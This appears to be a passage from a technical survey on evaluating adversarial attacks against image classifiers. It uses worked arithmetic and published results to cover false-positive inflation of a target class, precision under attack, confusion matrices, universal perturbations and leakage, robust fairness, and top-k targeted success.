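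If the classes differ in size, the simple average no longer holds, but a weighted sum is still exact. Let πₜ be the share of images that belong to class t. Summing (1 − πₜ)·FPR₀ over all classes, using each class's own baseline, again gives k − acc_k. Both results describe the classes as a group, so a particular class may have many more false reports than the average or almost none.

A low success rate can still be a large increase over the average baseline. In the transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, the SU attack reached the target on a transformer network for 0.9% of images. If the transformer classifies about 80% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, it would mistakenly assign about 0.02% of them to a given target class on average, so the attack has raised that rate roughly 45-fold.

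### What happens to precision

A person who acts on a report of t wants to know how likely the report is to be true. That probability is the precision:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the prevalence of t (the share of images that belong to it), TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR is the false-positive rate, with or without an attack.

Consider a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes and 80% accuracy. A typical class has a prevalence of 0.1%, a true-positive rate of 80% and a baseline of 0.02%. An attacker alters 1% of the images outside t, half of the altered images reach t, and the images of t stay as they were. For a stream of one million images, the counts are:

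| | No attack | Attack share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Images of t reported as t | 800 | 800 |
| Clean images of other classes reported as t | 200 | 198 |
| Altered images reported as t | 0 | 4,995 |
| False-positive rate of t | 0.02% | 0.52% |
| Precision | 80% | 13% |

The attack raises the false-positive rate about 26-fold. The share of t predictions that are false rises from one in five to about seven in eight, even though the attack alters only 1 in every 100 images.

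An operator who watches only overall accuracy would probably miss this. Even if every altered image lost its true label, accuracy over the whole stream would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, from 80% to 79.2%. The damage is concentrated in one class out of a thousand. The increase of half a percentage point in the false-positive rate also looks small, but it matters because t is rare. Half a percent of 999,000 images is several times the 1,000 images that really show t.

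Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to software that watches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

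Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Only 2 in 100,000 records are therefore signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every one of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, a drop in the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

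Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, and that designers would have to reduce it to levels that might be unattainable. Reducing the ordinary false-positive rate does little against a targeted attack. In the example with a million images, removing all 198 ordinary false positives would raise precision only from 13.3% to 13.8%. Once a·s is much larger than FPR₀, the false-positive rate depends almost entirely on the attack, and making the classifier more accurate on clean images gives almost no protection. The operator has to lower s by making the network more robust, or lower a by keeping altered images out.

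Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people tolerate. He found no experiments on intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. In the image example, half the reports of t are false when attackers alter about 0.12% of the images outside t, or one in 830. He also cites old advice to burglars to work while the building is in normal use, because staff used to false alarms are likely to be lax about another one. An attacker who can produce false positives at will can make staff lax in the same way.

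False alarms can also do harm when nobody ignores them. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* that a security system may respond to an induced false positive automatically, for instance by wiping important data. A steady stream of false positives can slow the system until it is unavailable for its real work. Precision does not measure these harms, which depend on the number of false reports and on what each one triggers.

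### Ratios with a small baseline

The ratio R is convenient for rare classes because a small absolute increase in the false-positive rate can make false reports far outnumber true ones. But because R divides by FPR₀, it can make a network look more vulnerable just because it makes fewer mistakes on clean images. Suppose two networks have baselines of 0.02% and 0.002%, and an attack on every image makes half of the altered images reach t on both. The ratio is 2,500 for the first network and 25,000 for the second.

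The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero, which happens in real experiments. Before Zhao and Stamm put stickers on their six road signs, they photographed each sign from eleven angles, and the classifier identified all 66 photographs correctly. No sign had a false positive, so these data give no ratio, although the attack worked in 86 of 90 photographs.

The difference stays finite and comparable across networks, but it has the opposite fault, as the half-point rise in the precision example showed. Reporting both FPR₀ and the rate under attack avoids both problems, since readers can calculate whichever form they need.

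### The unknown attack share

An evaluator can measure FPR₀ and s in a laboratory, but the attack share depends on how many people want to deceive a particular system and how often they try, and reliable figures are scarce. Axelsson found hardly any for real intrusion attempts and settled on one or two a day as not unreasonable. Biggio and colleagues leave the system's designer to choose the shares in their formula to suit the application.

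Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) explain in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that ordinary testing assumes future inputs will resemble the test set, but an intelligent adversary changes those inputs and adapts to the defences. A designer therefore can't predict how many attacks will come or of which kind. The paper recommends a what-if analysis, in which the designer specifies an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities and works out the consequences. Its model gives each class its own share of manipulated samples, while the untouched samples keep their usual distribution. In the paper's spam-filter example, the attacker alters all the spam and none of the legitimate mail. The equivalent for images is an attack share of 1 for every class except the chosen class t, and 0 for t.

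Other researchers also assume the shares. *t-DCF* (2018), a cost measure for systems that recognise speakers by voice, uses separate prior probabilities for genuine speakers, ordinary impostors and spoofing attacks. (It calls the genuine speakers "targets", which is nearly the reverse of a target class.) *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* averages the FAR over three simulated attacks with equal weights. That average would be a valid estimate for a real system only if the three attacks were equally common.

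The assumed share of attacked signs can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence helps. Zhao and Stamm rated their defences by accuracy on a mixture of half clean signs and half signs attacked with stickers. One defence, which reconstructs suspicious regions of the image six times in a row, restored the true label for 70% of the attacked signs but caused mistakes on 16.7% of the clean ones. Its accuracy on this mixture is 76.7%, compared with 50% for no defence. If only 1% of signs are attacked, the same defence scores 83.2%, while the undefended classifier scores 99%. The two are equal when about 19% of signs are attacked. Another of their defences restored the same 70% and caused no mistakes on clean signs, so it would help however few signs were attacked.

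The false-positive rate under attack is linear in a, so its two endpoints, FPR₀ at a = 0 and s at a = 1, determine it for every a, and there is no need to choose one value of a. The next table uses the classifier from the precision example, with s still at 50%.

| Attack share | False-positive rate | Ratio to baseline | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020% | 1 | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 1.25 | 76% |
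| 0.1% | 0.070% | 3.5 | 53% |
| 1% | 0.52% | 26 | 13% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 251 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 2,500 | 0.16% |

An operator can look up the share of altered images at which reports of t would become useless and consider whether attackers could plausibly reach it. One altered image in a hundred may be realistic for a public website where anyone can upload pictures, but it probably isn't for a camera inside a locked factory.

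### How many images a small rate needs

A baseline of 0.02% is difficult to measure. A test set of 50,000 images, spread evenly over 1,000 classes, contains 49,950 images outside t, and about ten of them would be expected to be false positives. The count would vary by chance, falling between 4 and 17 in all but about one test in forty. If a test produces ten false positives, the 95% confidence interval for FPR₀ runs from roughly 0.01% to 0.037%.

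This uncertainty carries over to the ratio. Suppose we attack 1,000 images and succeed on 500. The success rate is then known to within about three percentage points, but the ratio could be anything from about 1,400 to 5,200. Attacking more images would not narrow that range much, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate on clean images.

Many attack experiments use far fewer than 50,000 images. Zeng and colleagues, for example, used 1,000. On a set of that size, a network with a baseline of 0.02% would make 0.2 false reports of t on average, so the count is usually zero even though the rate is not. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false positives in 1,000 independent images would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.3%. A count of zero is therefore compatible with a baseline fifteen times as high as 0.02%. For the 66 clean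 road-sign photographs, the corresponding limit is about 4.4%, and even that is too low because eleven photographs of one sign are not independent.

To rule out a baseline false-positive rate above 0.02%, an evaluator would need to test about 15,000 images outside t and find no false positives. Estimating a baseline of 0.02% to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 false positives, and so about 500,000 images.

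Pooling the classes requires far fewer images. With 80% accuracy, 50,000 images produce about 10,000 errors, enough to estimate the average baseline to within about 2% of its value. This average is a reasonable basis for comparison if an experiment picks its targets at random. If the attacker wants one specific class, such as a false alarm for "knife", the comparison needs the baseline of that particular t.

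### "Type I" attacks and the false alarms of detectors

*Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the language of false positives for a different kind of attack. Statisticians call a false positive a Type I error and a false negative a Type II error. The paper calls the usual adversarial attack, which changes an image only slightly, a Type II attack. Its Type I attack changes the image so much that people see something else, while the classifier keeps its original answer. For example, it gradually turns a handwritten 3 that the network reads correctly into an 8 that the network still reads as a 3.

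The Type I and Type II labels treat the original class as the positive one. A slightly altered 3 that the network classifies as an 8 therefore counts only as a false negative, although it is also a false positive for class 8. Under this naming, the attacks that cause false-positive inflation are Type II attacks. Tang and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that a small change to a genuine 8 could make the network classify it as a 3, which is the same outcome as their Type I attack. They reply that the small-change attack has to start from a different image and that the two attacks exploit different defects. The small-change attack uses features that affect the classifier but not a person, while the Type I attack uses features that a person relies on but that don't affect the classifier.

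They illustrate the second defect with an artificial task in which a classifier must distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions. Their network was wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 random test points, but this low error rate did not reveal that it ignored ten of the 100 dimensions. They could therefore move any point on the inner sphere along those ten dimensions to the outer sphere without changing the network's answer.

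In the main experiment, Tang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs of faces to make each person appear to be of the other gender, while trying to ensure that FaceNet, a face-recognition network, still matched the altered face to the original. Thirty annotators judged the results. An attempt succeeded if FaceNet matched the two faces, the gender had visibly changed and the picture still looked like a face. The average success rate was 69.8%. This rate can't be compared with a targeted success rate at a fixed perturbation budget, because the method sets no such budget and has to change the image a great deal. It doesn't measure false-positive inflation either, because it isn't compared with how often FaceNet matches two unaltered photographs of different people.

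The other use concerns programs that try to detect adversarial images. Here a false positive is a clean image that the detector flags as attacked, and the definition doesn't involve the class t. One such method, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on an image and on a simplified copy, and rejects the image if the two outputs differ by more than a set threshold. Tang and colleagues tested it on 500 handwritten digits with three thresholds. At the lowest, it rejected 87% to 99.8% of the images from four small-change attacks, but also 23.4% of the clean digits. At the highest, it rejected 73% to 90% of the attacked images and 5% of the clean ones. At the same two thresholds, it rejected 30.6% and 7.6% of their own Type I images, only somewhat more than it rejected of the clean digits.

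Biometric researchers use the FAR and its spoof version for systems that decide who somebody is, and a separate pair of error rates for systems that decide whether a face or finger is real. Biggio and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two pairs. In the ISO vocabulary, the second pair consists of the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which is the share of genuine presentations the detector rejects, and the APCER, which is the share of attacks it lets through.

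Image classification would benefit from similar care, because one system can have both problems at once. Suppose the operator in the precision example adds a detector that catches 90% of altered images and rejects 5% of clean ones, regardless of class. False reports of t fall from about 5,190 to 690 per million images, and the precision of t recovers from 13% to about 53%. However, the detector also rejects about 49,500 clean images per million, or about eleven for every false report of t that it prevents.

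## Which classes gain false positives

An attack that makes a classifier mislabel images can raise the false-positive rate of many classes at once. The wrong labels may be spread evenly over the other classes or concentrated in one or two, and the attack's success rate can be the same in both cases.

### The confusion matrix under attack

A confusion matrix usually has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. The entry Nᵢⱼ is the number of images of class i that the classifier assigns to class j, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. To build the matrix under attack, an evaluator attacks every test image and counts the resulting labels.

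Row i shows where the images of class i go. If there are nᵢ of them, the share that leaves the class is

Eᵢ = 1 − Nᵢᵢ / nᵢ

Column j shows where the reports of class j come from. Its entries off the diagonal are the false positives of j, which gives

FPRⱼ = (sum of Nᵢⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (sum of nᵢ over all i ≠ j)

The invented counts below come from an untargeted attack on two networks, with 100 test images per class.

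| True class | Network A: cat | A: dog | A: fox | Network B: cat | B: dog | B: fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Dog | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Fox | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The attack succeeds on 40% of the images in every class on both networks, so the networks have the same overall and per-class success rates. But if a prediction of "fox" triggers an alarm, network B produces twice as many false alarms as network A.

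The average false-positive rate is 20% for both networks because it depends only on the overall error rate and the number of classes, as it does for clean images.

Targeted attacks need a separate matrix for each target, because the attacker alters the same image differently for each one. Taking column t from the matrix for each target t gives a table of success rates for every pair of source and target class. Averaging a column of this table gives the targeted risk that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define. A single average over the whole table doesn't show which classes gain false positives. With three classes, the average is 40% if every pair succeeds 40% of the time, but also if attacks aimed at "fox" succeed 80% of the time and all others 20%.

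Some papers put the true classes in the columns of the confusion matrix instead of the rows. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this, so a column sum in its matrix measures how often images of a class are misclassified. The axes are therefore worth checking before interpreting a published matrix.

### Universal perturbations and dominant labels

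A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and adds to many images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2017) introduced untargeted ones, designed only to make the network misclassify as many images as possible. The network still assigned images from many different classes to a few "dominant labels".

When there are many classes, the average false-positive rate can be very low even if one class gains many false positives. Suppose a pattern reduces a network's accuracy to 20% on 1,000 equally common classes. The average false-positive rate is 0.08%. If half of the misclassified images go to one label, that label's false-positive rate is about 40%, or 500 times the average.

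With a targeted universal perturbation, the attacker chooses the dominant label. Sarkar and colleagues generated such perturbations for each handwritten digit. Each one concentrates the false positives in one column of the matrix.

An attack that makes a classifier assign every image to the same class is easy to notice. A car that reads every road sign as "turn left" will soon be taken out of service, so an attacker may prefer a pattern that affects only one kind of sign.

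### Attacks on one source class

Two papers describe universal patterns that make a classifier assign images from one source class to t. In *Label Universal Targeted Attack*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2019) compute the pattern from batches in which half the images belong to the source class and half to other classes. Each step raises the probability of t for the source images and of the true class for the others. In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues also use half-and-half batches, but they stop pushing a source image toward t once t leads by a set margin, so that the source class does not dominate the computation.

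A pattern designed to send images of one class to the target class t also sends most images from other classes there, unless the attacker works to prevent it. When Benz and colleagues left out the part of the computation that protects the other classes, the pattern sent 98.0% of the source images to t on ImageNet, but also 74.5% of the images from other classes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 99.6% and 98.7%.

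Akhtar and colleagues call this side effect "leakage" and define it as the average share of images from non-source classes that the network classifies as t. Benz and colleagues report the same quantity under another name. Both groups compute patterns with an L∞ budget of 15 on the 0–255 scale and test them on new images. The table gives averages over five source–target class pairs for the faces and ten for everything else, with ranges where there are several networks.

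| Paper | Images | Source images reported as t | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and colleagues | ImageNet | 71.0–86.4% | 24.1–37.1% |
| Akhtar and colleagues | Faces | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Benz and colleagues | ImageNet | 73.2–77.2% | 13.7–17.6% |
| Benz and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 78.6–81.7% | 18.8–24.7% |
| Benz and colleagues | Satellite images | 94.2–95.9% | 26.6–30.6% |
| Benz and colleagues | Household objects | 99.5–99.8% | 27.5–31.9% |
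| Benz and colleagues | Traffic signs | 78.3–86.7% | 1.2–1.6% |

Leakage is very low only for faces and traffic signs. Akhtar and colleagues suspect this is because a face fills most of its picture, so the pattern picks up little that is unrelated to the person. Benz and colleagues point out that traffic signs of one class look very alike. Neither group tests its explanation.

The two sets of ImageNet results cover the same four networks but different pairs of classes, so the later paper's lower leakage may not come from a better method. Results for single pairs are also imprecise, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. If 38 of 50 source images reach t (76%), the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 87%.

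An attacker can trade success on the source class for lower leakage. For one pair of ImageNet classes, photocopiers reported as castles, Benz and colleagues varied the weight that the computation gives to protecting other classes:

| Weight | Source images reported as t | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 60.6% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 31.5% |
| 1 (used elsewhere) | 94% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 90% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.1% |

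Doubling the standard weight more than halves the leakage and lowers the success rate by four percentage points, or two of the 50 test images. A leakage figure is therefore hard to judge without the success rate from the same pattern, because even a leakage of 0.1% is not useful if the pattern no longer moves any source images.

Adding more source classes increases leakage. When Benz and colleagues sent three ImageNet classes to the same target, 62% to 70% of the source images reached it, but leakage rose to between 21% and 29%. Leakage was higher still for a printable patch, a small round picture that an attacker places in the scene. In three tests, the patch moved 80% to 96% of source images and 42% to 45% of images from other classes to the target. The paper shows photographs in which the patch has no effect on an object from another class, but they were hand-picked, and the measured leakage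 suggests that the patch would often affect such objects.

### What leakage does to the false-positive rate

Suppose an attacker adds the pattern to every image outside t. Let w be the source class's share of those images, q the share of source images that the network reports as t, and L the leakage. Then

FPRₜ = w·q + (1 − w)·L

With many classes, w is small, so the false-positive rate stays close to the leakage no matter how well the attack works on the source class.

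In one of Benz and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, the pattern made a VGG-16 network classify 89.0% of "turn right ahead" signs as "turn left ahead", with a leakage of 0.2%. If the dataset's 43 classes were equally common, w would be 1/42 and the false-positive rate of "turn left ahead" only about 2.3%. That rate, which comes from the column total, could make the problem look minor to an operator, although the row for right-turn signs shows that the network misreads nearly nine in ten of them.

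Low precision for "turn left ahead" would also reveal the attack. For every 100 signs of each class, the network would make about 97 false left-turn predictions and at most 100 true ones, so about half of its left-turn predictions would be wrong.

The same formula gives a very different result for ImageNet. Benz and colleagues report averages for VGG-16 of 76.2% for the source class and 17.6% for leakage. With w at 1/999, the false-positive rate is 17.7%, and the source class accounts for fewer than one in 200 of the false positives. Without leakage, the rate would be about 0.08%. Someone running the ImageNet classifier would see more than one in six of all images reported as t, so Benz and colleagues' claim that the attack raises little suspicion is less plausible here than for the traffic signs.

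Leakage matters only if the pattern reaches images of other classes, for instance when the attacker has tampered with a camera. An attacker who can choose which images to alter won't alter images of other classes, so L is just the rate of ordinary mistakes.

Leakage is an average, so, like a success rate, it can hide a class that gains or loses images. In the 43-class sign collection, 41 classes are neither source nor target. A leakage of 1.2% could mean that 1.2% of the signs in each of these classes move to t, or that 49% of the signs in one class move and none in the other 40 do. Neither paper reports leakage by class.

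### Leaving a class and arriving at one

How easily images leave a class and how easily they arrive at it are separate properties. Akhtar and colleagues measured how large a pattern had to be, with no limit on its size, to move 95% of one class's training images to another class. They did this for every ordered pair of five vehicle classes. Moving school buses to "airship" took an average L2 length of about 6,590, while moving airships to "school bus" took about 3,930.

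The required length, averaged over targets, ranged from about 3,860 when the source was an airship to 6,580 when it was a school bus, a difference of 70%. The easiest and hardest targets differed by only about 9% when averaged over sources. Each average excludes the class itself, which slightly affects the comparison, but the source clearly mattered more than the target among these five classes. Five kinds of vehicle on one network are too few to establish a general rule.

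Most research on differences between classes concerns adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images. Such networks may protect some classes much better than others, a problem researchers call "robust fairness". *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that still recognises 71.9% of ships under attack but only 21.2% of cats. The low accuracy for cats means that they are easy to disguise, but it doesn't measure how often the network mistakes other images for cats.

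Zhi and colleagues also report a confusion matrix in which cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs are mistaken for one another far more often than for vehicles. Because the attack was untargeted, they take the matrix to show which classes lie close together. They warn that attackers could find the weak classes and aim targeted attacks at them. Low accuracy for cats suggests that cat images are easy to push into other classes, but an attacker who wants false reports of "cat" needs the "cat" column, which shows how often other images are classified as cats. Even that column understates how many false positives a targeted attack could produce, because an untargeted attack usually pushes an image into the nearest wrong class, which may be "dog" even when "cat" is also reachable.

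*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measures errors both out of and into each class. For errors out of a class, it uses the diagonal of the matrix or the average number of attack steps needed to change the label. For errors into a class, it compares the distribution of labels after an untargeted attack with an even split across the classes. Classes with low robust accuracy tended to receive more of the attacked images. The precision of such a class can therefore fall both because its own images are labelled as other classes and because images from other classes are given its label. The paper does not make clear whether the distribution includes images that kept their true label, which a false-positive count would have to exclude.

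Sun and colleagues then trained networks with an extra term that discourages them from assigning attacked images disproportionately to particular classes. On CIFAR-10, the error rate of the weakest class under attack was modestly lower with this term, at 70.3% compared with 73.9% without it. That rate measures how many images of the class were misclassified, rather than how many other images were wrongly assigned to it. The results tables do not give the share of misclassified images assigned to each class after training, so they don't show whether the term evened out the false positives.

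Another of their experiments suggests that the two directions are closely linked. When they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and trained a new network, the error rate of the weakest remaining class fell from 81.2% to 49.3%. Removing four strong classes instead left it at 80.5%. Removing the weak classes takes out both the images that are hardest to protect and the labels that similar images would have been wrongly given, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

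Jin and colleagues set the matrix's diagonal to zero, so that each column sum is the share of one class's images that the network misclassifies under attack. The largest column sum is the error rate of the weakest class. They prove an upper bound on this error rate that depends partly on the matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value), then train the network to reduce that norm. Fine-tuning one CIFAR-10 network this way raised the accuracy of its weakest class from 23.2% to 36.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

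The reported accuracies again measure how often images of a class are misclassified, but the method should also limit how often other images are misclassified into that class. Swapping a matrix's rows and columns does not change its spectral norm, so the same bound applies to row sums and column sums. With ten classes, neither can exceed √10, or about 3.2, times the norm. In Jin and colleagues' matrix, a row sum is nine times the false-positive rate of a class if the classes are equally large. A small spectral norm therefore limits both the highest error rate and the highest false-positive rate of any class, though this limit is loose and covers only the untargeted attacks in the matrix.

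### Certified scores for each class

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compares classes without running any attack. For each image, it subtracts the highest score of any wrong class from the score of the true class, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a constant. The result is a certified lower bound on the L2 change needed to alter the label. Averaging these bounds over the images in each true class gives a score for how hard it is to make images leave that class.

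Shah and colleagues examined 22 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks and "dog" in the other four. Because the networks were trained in different ways, the researchers attribute the pattern to the images themselves.

Two of the five ImageNet networks had a class with an average score of 0.000. An image scores zero whenever the network does not rank its true class first, so an average this low means the network already misclassified nearly all of the class's images before any attack, or classified them correctly by only a tiny margin. The score therefore does not necessarily show a weakness to attack.

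Shah and colleagues also report that more robust networks treat their classes less equally, but this depends on the measure of inequality. They use the gap between the highest and lowest class scores, which tends to grow when all scores grow. In the CIFAR-10 network with the largest gap, scores run from 0.218 to 0.652, and in the one with the smallest, from 0.047 to 0.158. The first gap is about four times as wide, but the ratio of the highest score to the lowest is smaller in that network, at about 3.0 compared with 3.4. The paper also calculates a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, and this tends to be lower for the more robust networks on both image collections.

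The score uses the highest score that any wrong class receives for each image but discards which class it was, so it does not measure how many errors each class gains. Counting how often each class is the highest-scoring wrong class, and by how much it trails the correct one, would show which classes are likely to gain false positives under an untargeted attack. It would not prove that a class is safe from a targeted attack, because the attacker can choose a class other than the highest-scoring wrong one.

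## Top-k success and the rank of the target class

An attack that raises the target class t from 300th place to third counts as a failure under the top-1 success rate, but users of a service that shows five labels per image will see t in the list.

The target rank r is one plus the number of classes that score higher than t. Top-k success is the share of attacked source images for which t is among the first k classes:

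S_k = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[rᵢ ≤ k]

S₁ is the ordinary targeted success rate. A class among the first three is also among the first five, so S_k never falls as k grows. It reaches 100% when k equals the number of classes.

An untargeted attack has to push the true class out of the top k, so a larger k makes it harder. Top-5 success is therefore harder to achieve than top-1 success for an untargeted attack, but easier for a targeted attack, which only has to move the target class into the top five.

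Suppose a test of five images gives these invented ranks:

| Image | Rank of t, clean | Rank of t, attacked | Rank of true class, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 120 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 | 30 | 1 |

As k increases from 1 to 5, targeted success rises from 40% to 80% and untargeted success falls from 40% to 20%. Untargeted success falls because the attack pushed the true class out of the top five only on image 2. On images 1 and 3, t was already in the top five before the attack, so the attack accounts for only half of the 80%. Such clean successes become more common as k grows, which follows from the formula for the average baseline.

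At k = 1, a targeted success is always an untargeted success too, because only one class can come first. A longer list can include both t and the true class, as it does for image 1. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, measured how often the true class stays on the list. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and with a long search it reached the target on every one. The true class was still among the top five for 87.0% of the pictures, and its average rank was 2.6, so a user who sees five labels would often find the right one just below the attacker's. With a shorter search, which changed the pictures more, that share fell to 50.5%.

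### Top-5 success in transfer attacks

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported targeted transfer at both k = 1 and k = 5. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, and for each one they hand-picked a target class far in meaning from the true class. Their "matching rate" is the share of attacked images that the victim network assigns to the target.

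Images computed on a single network almost never reached the target on another. Averaged over the 20 pairs of different networks, the matching rate was about 1.6% at k = 1 and 4.4% at k = 5. The untargeted attack, in contrast, succeeded less often at the larger k. On average, it removed the true class from first place for about 80% of images but from the top five for only 58%.

Liu and colleagues then computed each image on four networks at once and tested it on the fifth:

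| Victim network | Target first | Target in top five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 87% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 86% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 51% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 32% |

On the three ResNets, t ranked second to fifth about as often as it ranked first. It was in the top five nearly nine times out of ten, although the top-1 rate alone would suggest that these networks resist more than half of the attacks. Few of these targets can have been in the top five before the attack, because Liu and colleagues picked them to be unlike the picture. The rates are imprecise because they come from only 100 images. The 95% confidence interval for VGG-16 is about 16% to 34% at k = 1 and 41% to 61% at k = 5.

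The gap between top-1 and top-5 success also appears on networks that the attacker used to compute the images. When VGG-16 was the victim, GoogLeNet was one of the four networks used in the attack, but it ranked t first for only 63% of the images, though t was in its top five for all of them. The attack had optimised the average score over the four networks, and t can have the highest average without ranking first on each one.

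Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial service that returns several labels per image and whose label set differs from ImageNet's. They could not compute an exact top-k count because the target often had no counterpart in Clarifai's labels, so they judged by eye whether the returned labels were close to the target. By this standard, 18% of the images computed on four networks succeeded, but only 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone. One image of rose hips, aimed at "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), received the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Measuring top-k success on such services requires first deciding which labels count as t, and the result depends on how generous that decision is.

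### From one rank to every k

A table can hold only a few values of k. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022), Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed recording the rank of the class of interest, which they call the interest class rank. The class of interest is the target class t in a targeted attack, where the attacker wants a low rank, and the true class in an untargeted attack, where the attacker wants a high rank. Anyone who has the rank for every image can calculate success at any k by counting.

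The paper's verbal definition of success is off by one. For targeted attacks, it requires the rank of the target class t to be "smaller than the given k", which would make success impossible at k = 1. For untargeted attacks, it accepts a true-class rank equal to k, so every image would count as a success at k = 1. The reported top-1 rates make sense only with the usual definitions, r ≤ k for the target class and r > k for the true class.

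Zhang and colleagues describe the rank as a single value that shows the strength of an attack at every k. This is true for one image, but their tables give the mean rank over 1,000 images, which does not determine S_k. Suppose one attack ranks t first on half of the images and 21st on the rest, while another ranks it 11th on all of them. Both have a mean rank of 11, but the first attack's success rate is 50% at both k = 5 and k = 20, while the second's is 0% at k = 5 and 100% at k = 20.

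The mean and the success rates are linked by an exact formula. With C classes,

mean rank = 1 + (1 − S₁) + (1 − S₂) + … + (1 − S_{C−1})

because an image whose target has rank r fails at every k from 1 to r − 1, and so adds r − 1 to the sum of failures. On ImageNet this sum has 999 terms, and 989 of them concern lists of more than ten labels, which few services would ever show. The mean is therefore mostly a measure of how badly the worst failures missed. In the example with five images, the mean rank of t is 7.6, and image 5 alone contributes 29 of the 33 places by which the targets missed first place.

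### Transfer from ResNet-50

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which loss (the quantity that the attack reduces) works best for targeted attacks. They used 1,000 images in ImageNet format, an L∞ budget of 16/255, a step size of 4/255 and 200 iterations. They also added three common aids to transfer: momentum, random image transformations and gradient smoothing.

The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for the target is

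CE(t) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)) − zₜ

Reducing it raises the logit of t and lowers the other logits in proportion to their current scores, so most of the downward push falls on the strongest rivals. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average cross-entropy over all classes. The logarithm is the same for every class and cancels, leaving

RCE(t) = (z₁ + … + z_C)/C − zₜ

The attack now raises t above the average logit and pushes all the other classes down equally. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary losses reward fooling the network quickly over moving the image as far as possible. In a transfer attack, the strongest rival class on the surrogate may also differ from the strongest on the victim.

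They also found that the logits of the networks they examined add up to almost zero. If so, the average in the formula hardly matters, and the new loss does nearly the same thing as the Logit attack, which just raises zₜ. The results are consistent with this, as the new loss reached 59.8% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 and Zeng and colleagues measured 61.9% for Logit on the same pair with a similar setup.

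The next table gives the mean target rank and top-1 success for images computed on ResNet-50. Po-Trip is an earlier loss based on a different measure of distance.

| Victim | Cross-entropy | Po-Trip | Zhang and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 23.61 / 41.3% | 18.46 / 53.7% | 3.67 / 74.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 22.19 / 38.2% | 13.84 / 55.3% | 4.51 / 70.2% |
| VGG-16 | 45.64 / 26.5% | 40.33 / 37.2% | 7.76 / 59.8% |
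| MobileNetV2 | 92.72 / 10.6% | 76.37 / 14.8% | 30.90 / 27.5% |
| Inception v3 | 245.79 / 3.4% | 215.26 / 6.7% | 157.35 / 9.3% |

The two measures put the losses in the same order for every victim. The mean rank also shows that, on VGG-16, failed attacks came closer to succeeding with the new loss than with cross-entropy. Among images whose target class did not reach first place, the average target rank was about 62 with cross-entropy and 18 with the new loss.

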